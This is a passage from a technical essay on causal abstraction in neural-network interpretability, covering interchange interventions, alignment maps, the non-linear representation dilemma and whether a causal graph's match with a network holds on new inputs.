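| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Y2 = 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | Y2 = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the match is exact. It holds for all three variables, whereas IIA checks only the output. Yet anyone who read the graph with this pairing would conclude that X2 causes the output.

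The mistake shows up if we allow the input (1, 0). The network's five values are then 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the paired values are 0, 1, 1. With X2 = 0, the graph predicts 0, 0, 0, which is wrong for both the intermediate variable and the output.

Similarly, suppose researchers ask a language model which country a city is in, and always write the question in that country's language. They propose a graph in which the language of the question determines the country, and the country determines the answer. They find where the model represents the country and swap that representation between questions, and the answer changes as predicted every time. A model that ignores the language and uses only the city's name would produce the same results. Asking about Berlin in French would reveal the mistake, because the graph predicts "France" and the model would answer "Germany".

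### Whether the graph is right about its own inputs

One could reply that the graph makes no mistakes on the inputs it is meant for. If (1, 0) can't occur, it seems unfair to count an error there against the graph.

The author answers that this confuses extensional agreement with the purpose of interpretability. We study a network's mechanism partly to predict its behaviour on inputs we haven't tried. If we know that a network adds its two inputs, we can predict its output for any two numbers. An account that names X2 as the cause doesn't let us do this, and the author holds that it is already mistaken on (0, 0) and (1, 1), before anyone tries another input. In a reply to a comment, the author distinguishes this from the familiar point that an account that fits some inputs may not fit the next.

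How much the reply achieves depends on what we take Y1 to stand for. The post lets a reader treat X1 and X2 as a single variable, the pair (X1, X2). If the only available pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), "read the first member of the pair" and "read the second" are the same function, since each gives 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). So the formal match correctly shows that the output follows the value the two inputs share, without implying that X2 matters and X1 doesn't.

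Labeling Y1 "the value of X2" introduces the false claim. An error in a label still matters, because people rely on labels to understand a graph. In the cities example, the explanation is "the language of the question determines the country", and the successful swaps support it no better than they support "the city's name determines the country".

### Adding the condition that the inputs are equal

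A commenter on the post suggests keeping the graph and attaching an explicit condition, x1 = x2. The commenter argues that networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs but fail on inputs constructed to break them. We want to explain the ordinary cases, so an explanation should be allowed to hold only within limits, as long as it states them.

The author accepts that the condition would be enough for the graph to make correct predictions, but replies that it wouldn't make the graph a good explanation of what the network does on those inputs.

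The rejoinder seems right. We can attach the condition x1 = x2 to the graph that pairs Y1 with X1 as well, and the two graphs then predict the same output but still differ on which input it comes from. We can't tell which graph is right under this condition, because it excludes the only inputs for which their predictions would differ.

The commenter is also right that some good explanations need conditions. The graph for the small ReLU network needs a condition on the size of the differences, because the network gives wrong answers when one difference is far larger than the other. That condition marks where a correct description of the mechanism stops working, whereas the condition x1 = x2 excludes the inputs on which an incorrect description would fail. A researcher who tests only inputs that meet the condition may be unable to tell the two cases apart. The graph that pairs Y1 with X1 needs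 no condition, but a researcher could learn this only by trying inputs on which x1 and x2 differ.

### Changing X1 and X2 separately

The obvious experiment is to change one input and leave the other alone, which an interchange intervention can do without a new input. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying only X2 changes X4 to 1 but leaves X3 and X5 at 0. The graph, with Y1 set to 1, predicts an output of 1, so the match fails. The swap in the other direction fails too. Of the four pairings of base and source, only the two with identical inputs succeed, so the IIA for Y1 is 50%, no better than guessing. If we pair Y1 with X1 instead, all four succeed.

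The wrong pairing therefore passes only because the puzzle's test does not intervene on Y1. An irrelevant variable in the middle of the graph would fail the test. For instance, if we pair Y2 with X4 and set X4 to 1 on the input (0, 0), the output stays at 0 while the graph predicts 1.

The author aims the puzzle at definitions like exact transformation, which lets researchers choose which interventions to translate. Constructive abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues define it in *Causal Abstraction*, is stricter because the match has to hold when we intervene on any variable's whole group of neurons. If the group for Y1 contains only X2, the required interventions include setting X2 alone, and the graph fails. The graph passes if the group contains both X1 and X2 and only (0, 0) and (1, 1) count as values, but then the match doesn't single out X2.

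*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) makes the related demand that anyone who leaves a component out of an explanation justify the omission causally. Omitting X4 is easy to justify because changing it never affects the output, but omitting X1 is not.

A defender of the match might say that these interventions don't count, because X1 and X2 are never unequal. The theory lets people exclude interventions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) gives each causal model a set of allowed interventions, since some may be impossible to carry out and others may be of no interest. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) define a strong abstraction as one that covers every intervention on the simpler model, but they consider this too strict for some applications. In one of their examples, they get a sensible abstraction by disallowing the problematic interventions.

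Neither reason for excluding an intervention works well here. Apart from the puzzle's stipulation, giving a network the input (1, 0) is no harder than giving it (1, 1). And changing X1 and X2 separately is of interest to anyone who wants to know which of them the output comes from.

Excluding interventions after seeing their results would be worse. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the danger with a dialogue. Omar has data on two quantities, A and B, that fit "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally well. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until the result fits her prediction, and she takes this as proof that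 she was right.

Sofia accepts an action as an intervention on B only when it has the effect she predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we interpret actions this way, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every experiment. So an experiment can refute a model only if we have already settled which actions count as which interventions.

The puzzle avoids this circularity by defining setting Y2 as setting X3 from the start. A researcher who wants to claim that X2 causes the output should likewise define what it means to set Y1 by itself before running the test. If it means changing X2 and leaving X1 alone, the experiment refutes the claim.

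### What it takes for a network to use a variable

The author relies on intuition to claim that X1 causes the output and X2 is irrelevant, but an interventionist can define this idea of "use" precisely. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a direct cause, or parent, of another if changing the first changes the second under some setting of all the other variables. X1 is a parent of X3, and X3 is a parent of X5. X2 is a parent only of X4, which is a parent of nothing, so no setting of the other variables makes the output depend on X2.

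So the graph gets a fact about interventions wrong. The puzzle is a good objection to treating a match under a chosen set of interventions as an account of the mechanism. It gives much weaker support to the author's view that causal abstraction has a fundamental limitation that can't easily be fixed, because swapping X2 is enough to fix the problem in this example.

The interventionist version has difficulties too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that counterfactual tests can miss causes when each of several is sufficient for the same effect. Suppose we change the network so that X5 is 1 whenever X3 or X4 is 1. On the input (1, 1), setting X3 to 0 leaves the output at 1, and so does setting X4 to 0. A researcher who tried only these changes would conclude that the network uses neither X3 nor X4. The definition of a parent correctly includes both, because each makes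 a difference when we hold the other at 0, but the researcher has to think of changing both.

That definition can also count variables as used when they are not. Suppose X5 copies X3 and depends on X4 only when X3 is missing. X4 is a parent of the output, but it contributes nothing in an ordinary run. We could count a variable as used only if changing it alters the output while the other variable keeps its ordinary value. But in the network where either variable is sufficient, that rule would again count neither variable as used on the input (1, 1).

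The interventionist also needs to know which variables to hold fixed. In the circuit with D1 and D2, changing D1 while holding D2 fixed never changes the output, so by the interventionist's criterion the circuit doesn't use D1. After the translation, we hold Y2 fixed instead, and changing Y1 changes the output. The same criterion now implies that the circuit uses Y1, even though Y1 and D1 are the same variable.

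In the two-input puzzle, everyone agrees that X1 to X5 are the network's variables, so the question of which one it uses has a clear answer. For a trained network, researchers often get the variables from an alignment map, and a different map can give a different answer. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting a map as unnatural requires appealing to something beyond a purely interventionist account of explanation.

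## The view that a match means little without assumptions about how information is encoded

In the circuit with D1 and D2, a map produced a perfect match by rewriting the variable that held the final answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves a similar but more general result. If researchers may use any invertible map, every network that solves a task matches every graph that solves that task, under assumptions that many real networks seem to meet.

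### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that copy a value from a run that already contained a swap in an earlier layer. It rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it often holds | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | Text and digital images meet this condition | Inputs made of arbitrary real numbers |
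| No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations | Transformers with random weights almost certainly meet it | ReLUs and narrow layers can merge inputs |
| From every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output | Language models seem able to produce every token in practice | A model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first |
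| The network has room for the graph's variables in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in every layer | Modern networks are much larger than the usual graphs | A graph may have more steps than the network has layers |
| The network solves the task | Researchers rarely try to explain how a network does something it can't do | Untrained networks |

The least obvious assumption is that the model loses no information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if the weights and activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

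Real computers round their numbers, so any set of fixed-size inputs is finite and could be listed. This supports one of the assumptions, but the proof about transformers ignores rounding. The theorem is therefore an idealisation, though probably a close one for large networks.

### How a map can match any graph

The shapes version of hierarchical equality illustrates the argument. It has 81 possible inputs, which we number from 1 to 81, and we use a graph whose only intermediate variable is Y1. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that their joint state is different for every input. The map re-describes the state for input 17 as (17, 17), the state for input 42 as (42, 42), and so on. We pair Y1 with the first coordinate and leave the second unpaired.

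Each coordinate now identifies the whole input. To read Y1 from the first coordinate, we look up the input with that number and check whether its first two objects match.

Suppose the base is input 17 (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source is input 42 (square, square, triangle, triangle). If we copy the first coordinate from the source into the base run, we get (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. Y1 is True in both runs, so the graph predicts False, and we choose activations from which the later layers output False. We do the same for the other 6,479 mixed pairs, using different activations each time so that the map stays invertible.

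We can match the rival graph, which stores x1, just as easily. In that graph, the swap replaces the first pentagon with a square, so neither pair of objects matches and the output should be True. We keep the same numbering but let (42, 17) stand for activations that lead to True. The two graphs predict different outputs for this swap, yet both match the same network perfectly.

Neither match depends on how the network compares shapes. We built the map from the graph's answer for every base and source, and the later layers only had to turn the activations we chose into an output. When the base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its own answer, so the theorem requires a network that solves the task.

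The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Even with infinitely many inputs, there are always enough unused activations to choose from, because there are more real numbers than items on any list. The map need not be continuous, so two almost identical patterns of activation can receive unrelated coordinates. Geiger and colleagues call this an even stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle.

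### Hierarchical equality with more powerful maps

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent could find such a map. To see what training finds, Sutter and colleagues returned to hierarchical equality, with each object now a list of four numbers. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and got more than 99% of inputs right. For each graph, they trained maps on 1,280,000 swaps and tested them on another 10,000.

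They compared swaps of individual neurons, linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, and ten-layer reversible neural networks. Swapping individual neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With linear maps, the graph with Y1 and the graph with both Y1 and Y2 scored much worse in the model's third layer than in its earlier layers, as in the original DAS experiments. With reversible networks, both graphs scored close to 100% in every layer of the model.

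The choice of map affects what researchers can conclude about where a computation happens. Someone using linear maps would probably say that the network makes its comparisons early and has combined them by the third layer. The more powerful maps don't show this, because they succeed at every layer.

Sutter and colleagues then tested networks with random weights. Their most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer for the graph with both equality variables, where chance is 50%. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well.

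The untrained networks can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They also don't implement the graph under Geiger and colleagues' definition, which requires the network and the graph to agree when there is no intervention. IIA can fail to detect this because it scores swaps, most of which involve two different inputs. The experiment does show that a trained map can perform much of the computation that produces the right answers, even on inputs not used in training.

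### The graph that stayed near 50%

The graph that stores x1 was an exception. Its IIA on the trained network stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map, although by the theorem a perfect map should exist. A search found no two inputs with the same activations, which suggests that the network had not discarded the identity of the first object.

Sutter and colleagues found a better explanation by looking at the training data. With the usual 1,280,000 swaps, the reversible network couldn't get above 55% accuracy even on its training swaps. With only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99%. The reversible network apparently had enough capacity to memorise a small set of swaps, but not to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

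They also measured distances between the network's states. Among the raw inputs, the closest pair with different values of Y1 or Y2 was about twice as far apart as the closest pair with the same values. This ratio rose to about 19 in the first layer and about 45 in the third. The trained network had moved inputs with the same equality values very close together. To swap x1, a map would have to separate these nearly identical states again.

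Some maps partly succeeded for this graph during the first half of training, especially in the third layer, but their scores fell in the second half. So training seems to have made one graph easier to match and another harder. This is some evidence that the equalities are important to the network's computation. It also suggests that even a nonlinear map can be informative if its capacity is limited, though researchers would need to know how much capacity to allow.

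### Language models that cannot do the task

The experiments on language models used indirect object identification. In one example, the text mentions Juana and then Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The graph has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The graph then outputs the other person's name. Copying this variable's value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should make the model answer "Kristi" instead.

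Sutter and colleagues tested this graph on Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps at the middle layer gave near-perfect IIA for all four models at random initialisation.

For the two smaller models, IIA was lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these models' activations point in similar directions, which makes the relevant information harder for the map to extract. Whatever the reason, a test of whether a network uses a mechanism shouldn't give its best score before the network has learned anything.

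They followed the 410-million-parameter model through training in more detail. It began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout, while a four-layer map did well at most steps but dipped at step 1,000. The researchers think the model may have relied on overall word frequencies at that point and mostly ignored the sentence. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached 100%.

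Linear maps scored almost perfectly only on the fully trained model. Their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, which makes them look more trustworthy. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even a linear map can partly learn the task.

### The trade-off between complexity and accuracy

These results lead to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A simple map may miss a variable that the network encodes in a complicated way, while a powerful map may get a high IIA through its own computation. They know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a higher IIA justifies.

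Restricting maps to linear ones would solve this problem if networks encoded everything linearly. Researchers disagree about whether they do, and some of the disagreement is over what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a nonlinear representation, but Geiger and colleagues cite the same paper for linear features with more than one dimension. Both descriptions make sense. No single direction gives the day of the week, but the circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that an intervention can swap all of it.

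A similar debate took place over probes. A simple probe can miss information that is hard to read, while a complex one can learn to compute the answer itself. If a layer loses no information about its input, a powerful enough probe can recover any property of the input from it, so the probe's success is little evidence of what the network has computed.

Researchers turned to interventions partly because a powerful probe can compute a property that the network never computed. But interventions that use a trained alignment map can have the same problem. A powerful map can compute the graph's answer itself and write in activations that make the network produce it.

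Researchers proposed several remedies for probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for how much a probe could memorise. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured how a probe's accuracy changed with its complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes that favoured short descriptions of the data. Sutter and colleagues say none of this settled the debate, and they don't claim to have settled it for maps. They feel the results on Pythia favour linear representations, because the linear scores followed the model's progress, but they admit they can't justify this intuition formally.

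### What the theorem does not guarantee

One reply is that researchers may not find a map even if one exists. The map in the proof depends on complete knowledge of both the network and the graph, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. Training on a limited number of swaps might not produce that map, and a map found this way might not work on new inputs.

They saw this limit in another experiment with indirect object identification. The nonlinear map scored poorly when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A map that had captured how the model identifies the giver should not depend on the giver's name.

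This reply only partly solves the problem. In the main experiments, the maps generalised to new swaps of the same kind even on networks with random weights. A held-out test set can therefore rule out simple memorisation of the training swaps without showing that the network does the computation. The test has to differ from the training data in a way that matters to the hypothesis.

Geiger and colleagues discuss the theorem in their paper on computational explanation. They say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps, and take this as a sign of how contrived the maps are. The networks did fail on the graph that stores x1, but the claim does not hold for the results as a whole. Reversible networks matched the other hierarchical equality graphs almost perfectly, and did the same for untrained Pythia models.

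Since their minimal notion of implementation allows such maps, Geiger and colleagues ask what the theorem tells us. They compare it with results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People usually welcome these results because they let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from its successful behaviour. They suggest reading the new theorem similarly, as a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of any suitable graph.

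In principle, the recipe could be used to control the network, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn from it. To build the map in the example with 81 inputs, we needed the graph's output for each mixed pair and a set of activations that would make the network produce that output. Once we have these, we can't learn anything new about the network from the match.

Geiger and colleagues also want a good explanation to predict new behaviour, which they say requires some understanding of how the system learns. People tend to propose short, general algorithms, and there is evidence that humans and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions. In some networks, a general algorithm gradually replaces memorised answers at about the time the network starts to do well on new inputs. If networks do tend to learn compact solutions, a simple graph is a reasonable guess about a trained network,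 but we have no such reason to expect a network with random weights to follow that graph.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Sutter and colleagues call a match under an arbitrary map vacuous, while Geiger and colleagues call it implementation but don't expect it to explain much. On either view, researchers need a reason beyond a high IIA to trust a particular map.

### When the prediction decides what counts as an intervention

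Work by Jørgensen and colleagues on causal models in general helps explain why unrestricted maps cause this trouble. They distinguish an action, which a person performs in the world, from an intervention, which is an operation inside a model. To test the model, we need an interpretation, a rule for which actions count as which interventions.

A natural rule is to use the model's own definition of an intervention. An action then counts as setting B to 5 if it makes B equal 5, leaves every other variable depending on its causes as it does in the model, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its effects are the ones the model predicts for the intervention. Any action with different effects doesn't count, which is why Omar's experiments could never prove Sofia wrong.

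Their cholesterol example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose one unit of LDL cholesterol raises a heart disease score by 2, while one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A researcher who measures only total cholesterol fits a model to ordinary data, and the model predicts that raising the total by one unit raises the score by 0.5. But raising the total by one unit changes the score by +2 if the increase is all LDL and by -1 if it is all HDL.

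The model seems to be wrong, but its defender can say that neither action intervened on total cholesterol alone, because each also changed how the score depends on it.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that the problem is hard to avoid. They consider four requirements for an interpretation:

- If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
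- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher has included in the model.
- An action that creates a dependency ruled out by the graph doesn't count as any intervention.

Any interpretation that meets all four requirements is the circular one, at least for actions that affect the variables. Suppose an action counts as setting B to 5 but doesn't have the predicted effects. If it created no forbidden dependencies, we can describe a more complicated intervention, perhaps on every variable at once, that predicts exactly what happened. Adding this intervention to our list can't change how we already classified the action, but the action now also counts as the complicated intervention, because it has the effects that intervention predicts. It therefore counts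 as two interventions with different predictions, which the requirements forbid.

To make a model testable, researchers have to give up at least one requirement. For instance, they could insist that every action is an intervention on a single variable and reject the model if it can't explain the result that way. This would also reject some useful models, because real actions often change several variables.

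### How far this applies to alignment maps

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction leads to an infinite regress unless researchers specify an interpretation. Their formal results are about probability distributions in causal models, so they don't transfer directly to alignment maps. Still, a map plays a similar role to an interpretation, because it determines which changes to a network's activations count as setting Y2 to True. DAS trains the map until the network's outputs agree with the graph.

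If researchers allow any invertible map, the two theorems look very similar. Sutter and colleagues start with a network and a graph that agree on ordinary inputs, and show that some map makes them agree under every swap. Jørgensen and colleagues start with a model that fits ordinary data, and show that the circular interpretation makes it agree with every experiment. In both cases, the interventions can't refute a hypothesis that already fits ordinary behaviour.

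But DAS as people normally use it is less circular than Sofia's method. She can reclassify each action after seeing the result, while DAS uses a single map for all the swaps, and researchers fix it before they test it on new ones. If the family of maps is restricted, a graph can fail, as the one that stores x1 did. The risk of circularity therefore depends on how flexible the map is and how much the test swaps differ from the training swaps.

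Jørgensen and colleagues also consider an interpretation that counts only the simplest actions that would carry out an intervention. This restriction resembles a limit on the complexity of maps. In their example, a person can stand in any of six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even ones −1. The model includes only the side and the reward, and predicts that going left gives +1 two times out of three.

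Whether this model passes depends on what "simplest" means. If the simplest action is the least specific one, the person goes left by choosing at random among positions 1, 2 and 3, and the model is right. If it is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2, the closest, and always gets −1, so the model is wrong.

Researchers who limit the complexity of maps must also choose how to measure it. They could count the layers of a reversible network, the width of those layers or the number of coordinates paired with each variable, and different measures could favour different graphs. Jørgensen and colleagues say that the measure of complexity should come from outside the model. For alignment maps, this means researchers need a reason for the limit other than the IIA it gives their preferred graph.

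### Choosing the maps beforehand

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. If researchers have reason to think that a network encodes the relevant features linearly, they can restrict themselves to linear maps. Otherwise, they may have to report how IIA changes as the maps become more complex. This approach depends heavily on evidence about encoding that researchers must obtain in some other way.

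Geiger and colleagues mention two philosophical proposals that would narrow the choice. We could allow only maps that correspond to natural parts of the system, or we could begin with an independent account of what its internal states represent. Neither proposal yet gives researchers a rule they could apply to a layer of a language model.

For language tasks, linguistic theory could provide a more specific constraint. Many linguists think that "which book did Mary read?" and "the book that Mary read" involve the same kind of link between a phrase and the position where we interpret it, here as the object of "read". If a language model has a variable for this link, a map trained on questions should also work on relative clauses. Geiger and colleagues cite Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), who used interventions to find structure that such constructions share.

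A constraint like this would rule out maps that treat each type of sentence separately. Its advantage is that linguists developed the theory for other reasons, so nobody chose it to improve the score. But it restricts how a map behaves across sentences more than it restricts the map's mathematical form, and a language model might not process sentences as the theory describes. If the map failed on relative clauses, researchers would have to work out whether the graph or the constraint was wrong.

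## Whether the graph still fits on other inputs

When researchers train a map on questions and test it on relative clauses, the match may fail even though the network, graph and map are unchanged, because a match holds only over a particular set of inputs. The inputs determine which runs the researchers compare and which internal values they can copy, since an interchange intervention takes its value from a run on a source input.

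### What the input set decides

Geiger and colleagues checked their hand-built network on the 81 inputs that three shapes allow. A fourth shape would raise the number of inputs to 256 and the number of pairs of a base and one source input from 6,561 to 65,536. The original result covers none of the added inputs or pairs. The input neurons can take any numerical values, but the map from values to shapes is defined only at the three points that stand for a shape.

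Sutter and colleagues include this limit in their definition of a match. Their input-restricted abstraction has to hold only under interventions whose values come from runs on the input set.

Even the small ReLU network for hierarchical equality needs the restriction. Its map sets Y1 to True when the first two hidden neurons are equal. If we set both neurons to 1 while the second pair of objects matches, the map makes Y1 True and the graph predicts True. But the network adds the two neurons, treats the sum as a distance of 2 and outputs False. No input makes both neurons equal and above zero, so an input-restricted match doesn't have to cover this case.

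Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, reach a similar notion using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. They describe abstraction as consistency between queries, such as "what is the output for this input if these variables take these values?" Translating the network's input into the graph's terms and then running the query on the graph must give the same result as running the matching query on the network and then translating its output. In an interchange abstraction, the queries are interchange interventions, each specified by the variables to change and the source inputs that supply their values. If the network needs an alignment map first, they call the combination an iso-interchange abstraction.

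Sutter and colleagues start from all possible interventions and remove those whose values no input can produce, while Lorenz and Tull choose the interchange queries at the outset. Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter version, iso-constructive abstraction, in which we can set the re-described variables to any value, whether or not an input produces it. In their causal models, each variable has a finite set of values, so the possible inputs are part of the model. Adding inputs makes a different model, and we have to check the match again.

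### Where the ReLU equality network stops matching

For the small ReLU network, we can calculate exactly where the match with the graph ends. If a is the distance between x1 and x2, and b is the distance between x3 and x4, the network outputs ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b), where zero means True. When a is the larger distance, the expression inside the ReLU is 0.01a − 1.99b, which is positive when a is more than 199 times b. The formula is symmetric in a and b, so the network answers True unless one distance is more than 199 times the other.

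This rule gives the right answer whenever at least one pair matches. If both distances are zero, the network says True, and if only one is zero, the other is more than 199 times as large and the network says False. The network can go wrong only when both pairs differ:

| Input | a | b | Sum before the last ReLU | Network | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 1, 0 | 100 | 1 | −0.99 | True | True |
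| 200, 0, 1, 0 | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | False | True |
| 200, 0, 200, 0 | 200 | 200 | −396 | True | True |
| 1, 0, 0.004, 0 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | False | True |

Whether the network fails depends only on the ratio of the distances, not on the size of the numbers. The third input has large numbers and passes, while the fourth fails even though all its numbers are between 0 and 1. Changing the last two weights moves the limit but can't remove it. With −0.999 in place of −0.99, the limit is 1,999, and with −1 the network outputs True for every input.

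This is consistent with Geiger and colleagues' result, which is correct for all 16 inputs it covers. Their neurons hold real numbers, but the graph's inputs can only be 0 or 1, and the map carries each input across unchanged, so an input of 200 has no counterpart in the graph.

A larger input set can break the match even if the network answers every input in it correctly. Suppose one group of inputs is made of 0s and 1s, and another of 0s and 200s. Within each group, all nonzero distances are equal, so the network is always right and every swap succeeds. Now take 200, 0, 200, 0 as the base and 1, 0, 1, 0 as the source, and copy Y2. The base run now has distances of 200 and 1, so the network outputs False, while the graph gives True. If we draw the base and the source at random from the two groups, half of the swaps are between groups, and a quarter of those fail. IIA is then 87.5%, although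 ordinary accuracy is 100%.

These failures suggest that the graph's last step is wrong. For any input, the network represents whether each pair matches, but it never tests whether Y1 and Y2 are equal. A graph that stored the two distances and checked whether either was more than 199 times the other would predict the output for all real numbers.

### A network that breaks the match on the next input

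For the ReLU network, we could work out the limit from the weights. But tests alone can never rule out such a limit, as a commenter's construction shows in the replies to *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, the post with the two-input puzzle.

A graph can match a network perfectly on n inputs and fail on the next one. Suppose the possible inputs are numbered, and a graph matches a network on the first n. A second network could differ only in how it computes its output, using the original rule for inputs up to n and giving a fixed answer for all later inputs, chosen to differ from the graph's prediction for input n + 1. Swapping an intermediate variable doesn't change which base input a network is running, so the two networks behave identically on the first n inputs, both in ordinary runs and under every swap. The graph therefore matches the second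 network on those inputs too.

In the commenter's version, each input includes a number that has no effect up to n, but above n the network adds 1 to everything it computes. The new input can then be an old one with a new number attached, as if the date at the top of a prompt had no effect on a language model until a certain day.

This proves that a match on a finite set of inputs doesn't guarantee a match on others, however many interventions researchers try. The same is true of any general claim based on a finite number of tests, and the post's author agrees that the result isn't surprising. The author concludes that people in the field should think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

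Extending test results to new inputs assumes, among other things, that the new inputs come from the same source as the tested ones. If 3,000 independent, randomly drawn swaps all succeed, a failure rate above 0.1% is unlikely. But this bound doesn't apply to inputs from other sources or to inputs chosen to cause a failure.

We also have to assume that training is more likely to produce the first network than the second. Both would fit the training data equally well if it contained only the first n inputs, so something else about training has to favour the first. A tendency towards compact solutions would do so, because the second network needs extra machinery for its extra rule. We can't tell from the construction how strong that tendency is in a large language model, or how often training produces special cases. Geiger and colleagues have a related worry that methods such as DAS might find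 a variable that the network has only on the narrow set of inputs used in the search. They expect this to matter more as search methods become more powerful and overfit more easily.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

If a graph fits only some inputs, researchers can try to find out which. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly and find a candidate place for the variable, either with DAS or by copying whole activation vectors. They then try swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs and call two inputs interchangeable if the swaps succeed in both directions. Next, they search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are interchangeable. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

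Their first test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. They deliberately began with a graph that had only one variable, the final answer. At one early position, DAS found a match for this variable with an IIA of about 78%.

The buckets explained this middling score. In one bucket, "A and B" was always false, so the answer was C. In the other, it was always true, so the answer was always True. Swaps within a bucket nearly always worked, but swaps between buckets often failed, as expected if that position held only C. If it did, 81% of swaps should succeed, which is close to the measured score.

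In this case, the partial fit was a sign of a missing variable, which Li and colleagues identified from the buckets as "A and B". After they added it, DAS found a near-perfect match for it at a later position. Repeating the procedure at an earlier position separated A from B. The resulting graph agrees with the formula as written rather than with the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

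The second task used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model. Each prompt describes ten people filling containers ("John fills a cup with beer") and ends with a question about who filled one of them. In the proposed graph, the model looks up the answer by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found that this held near the ends of the list but not in the middle. Among 512 prompts, only 24% of pairs were interchangeable. In most prompts in the successful bucket, the question was about one of the first three positions or the last one.

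A classifier that used only the position selected a set of new prompts with an IIA of 90%. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and the prompts it selected had an IIA of 98%. The buckets are therefore unlikely to be an accident of the sample, which is a risk when researchers select inputs because their swaps succeed.

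The results on the third task are less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that holds the language people speak in a city. They used a version of DAS that also tries to leave other facts, such as the country and time zone, unchanged. On held-out swaps, the IIA was 14.3%. The method found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But when a swap is between two English-speaking cities, the graph predicts "English", and an intervention that did nothing would give the same answer. These scores are therefore no evidence that the subspace carries the language. Li and colleagues also conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

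A high score within a bucket is therefore informative only if the swaps there should change the answer. They should in the container task, because the successful bucket contains several positions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and a candidate graph to start from, and that they tested mostly graphs with a single variable. They also leave out the model's mistakes, although wrong answers helped to reveal the addition in the study of months.

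### Using several graphs for one network

A network might also do different things on different inputs, in which case no single simple graph would fit all of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* assigns each input to one of several graphs. Inputs that fit none of them go to a trivial graph, which shows only that the input determines the output. Because the trivial graph is always right but explains nothing, the paper reports both the IIA and the share of inputs assigned to a graph that describes intermediate steps.

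In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, researchers could find each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total remained. Between those layers, graphs in which two of the numbers were already added fitted partially, and the graph that added the first two fitted best. The model seemed to move gradually from one stage to the next, at different layers for different inputs. At layer 7, combinations of graphs covered more inputs than single graphs when the researchers required an IIA of at least 90%, but single graphs covered just as many when they required 80%.

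The other experiment used logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, single graphs covered half of the inputs or fewer when every swap had to succeed. One combination of graphs covered 75%, and another covered 88%.

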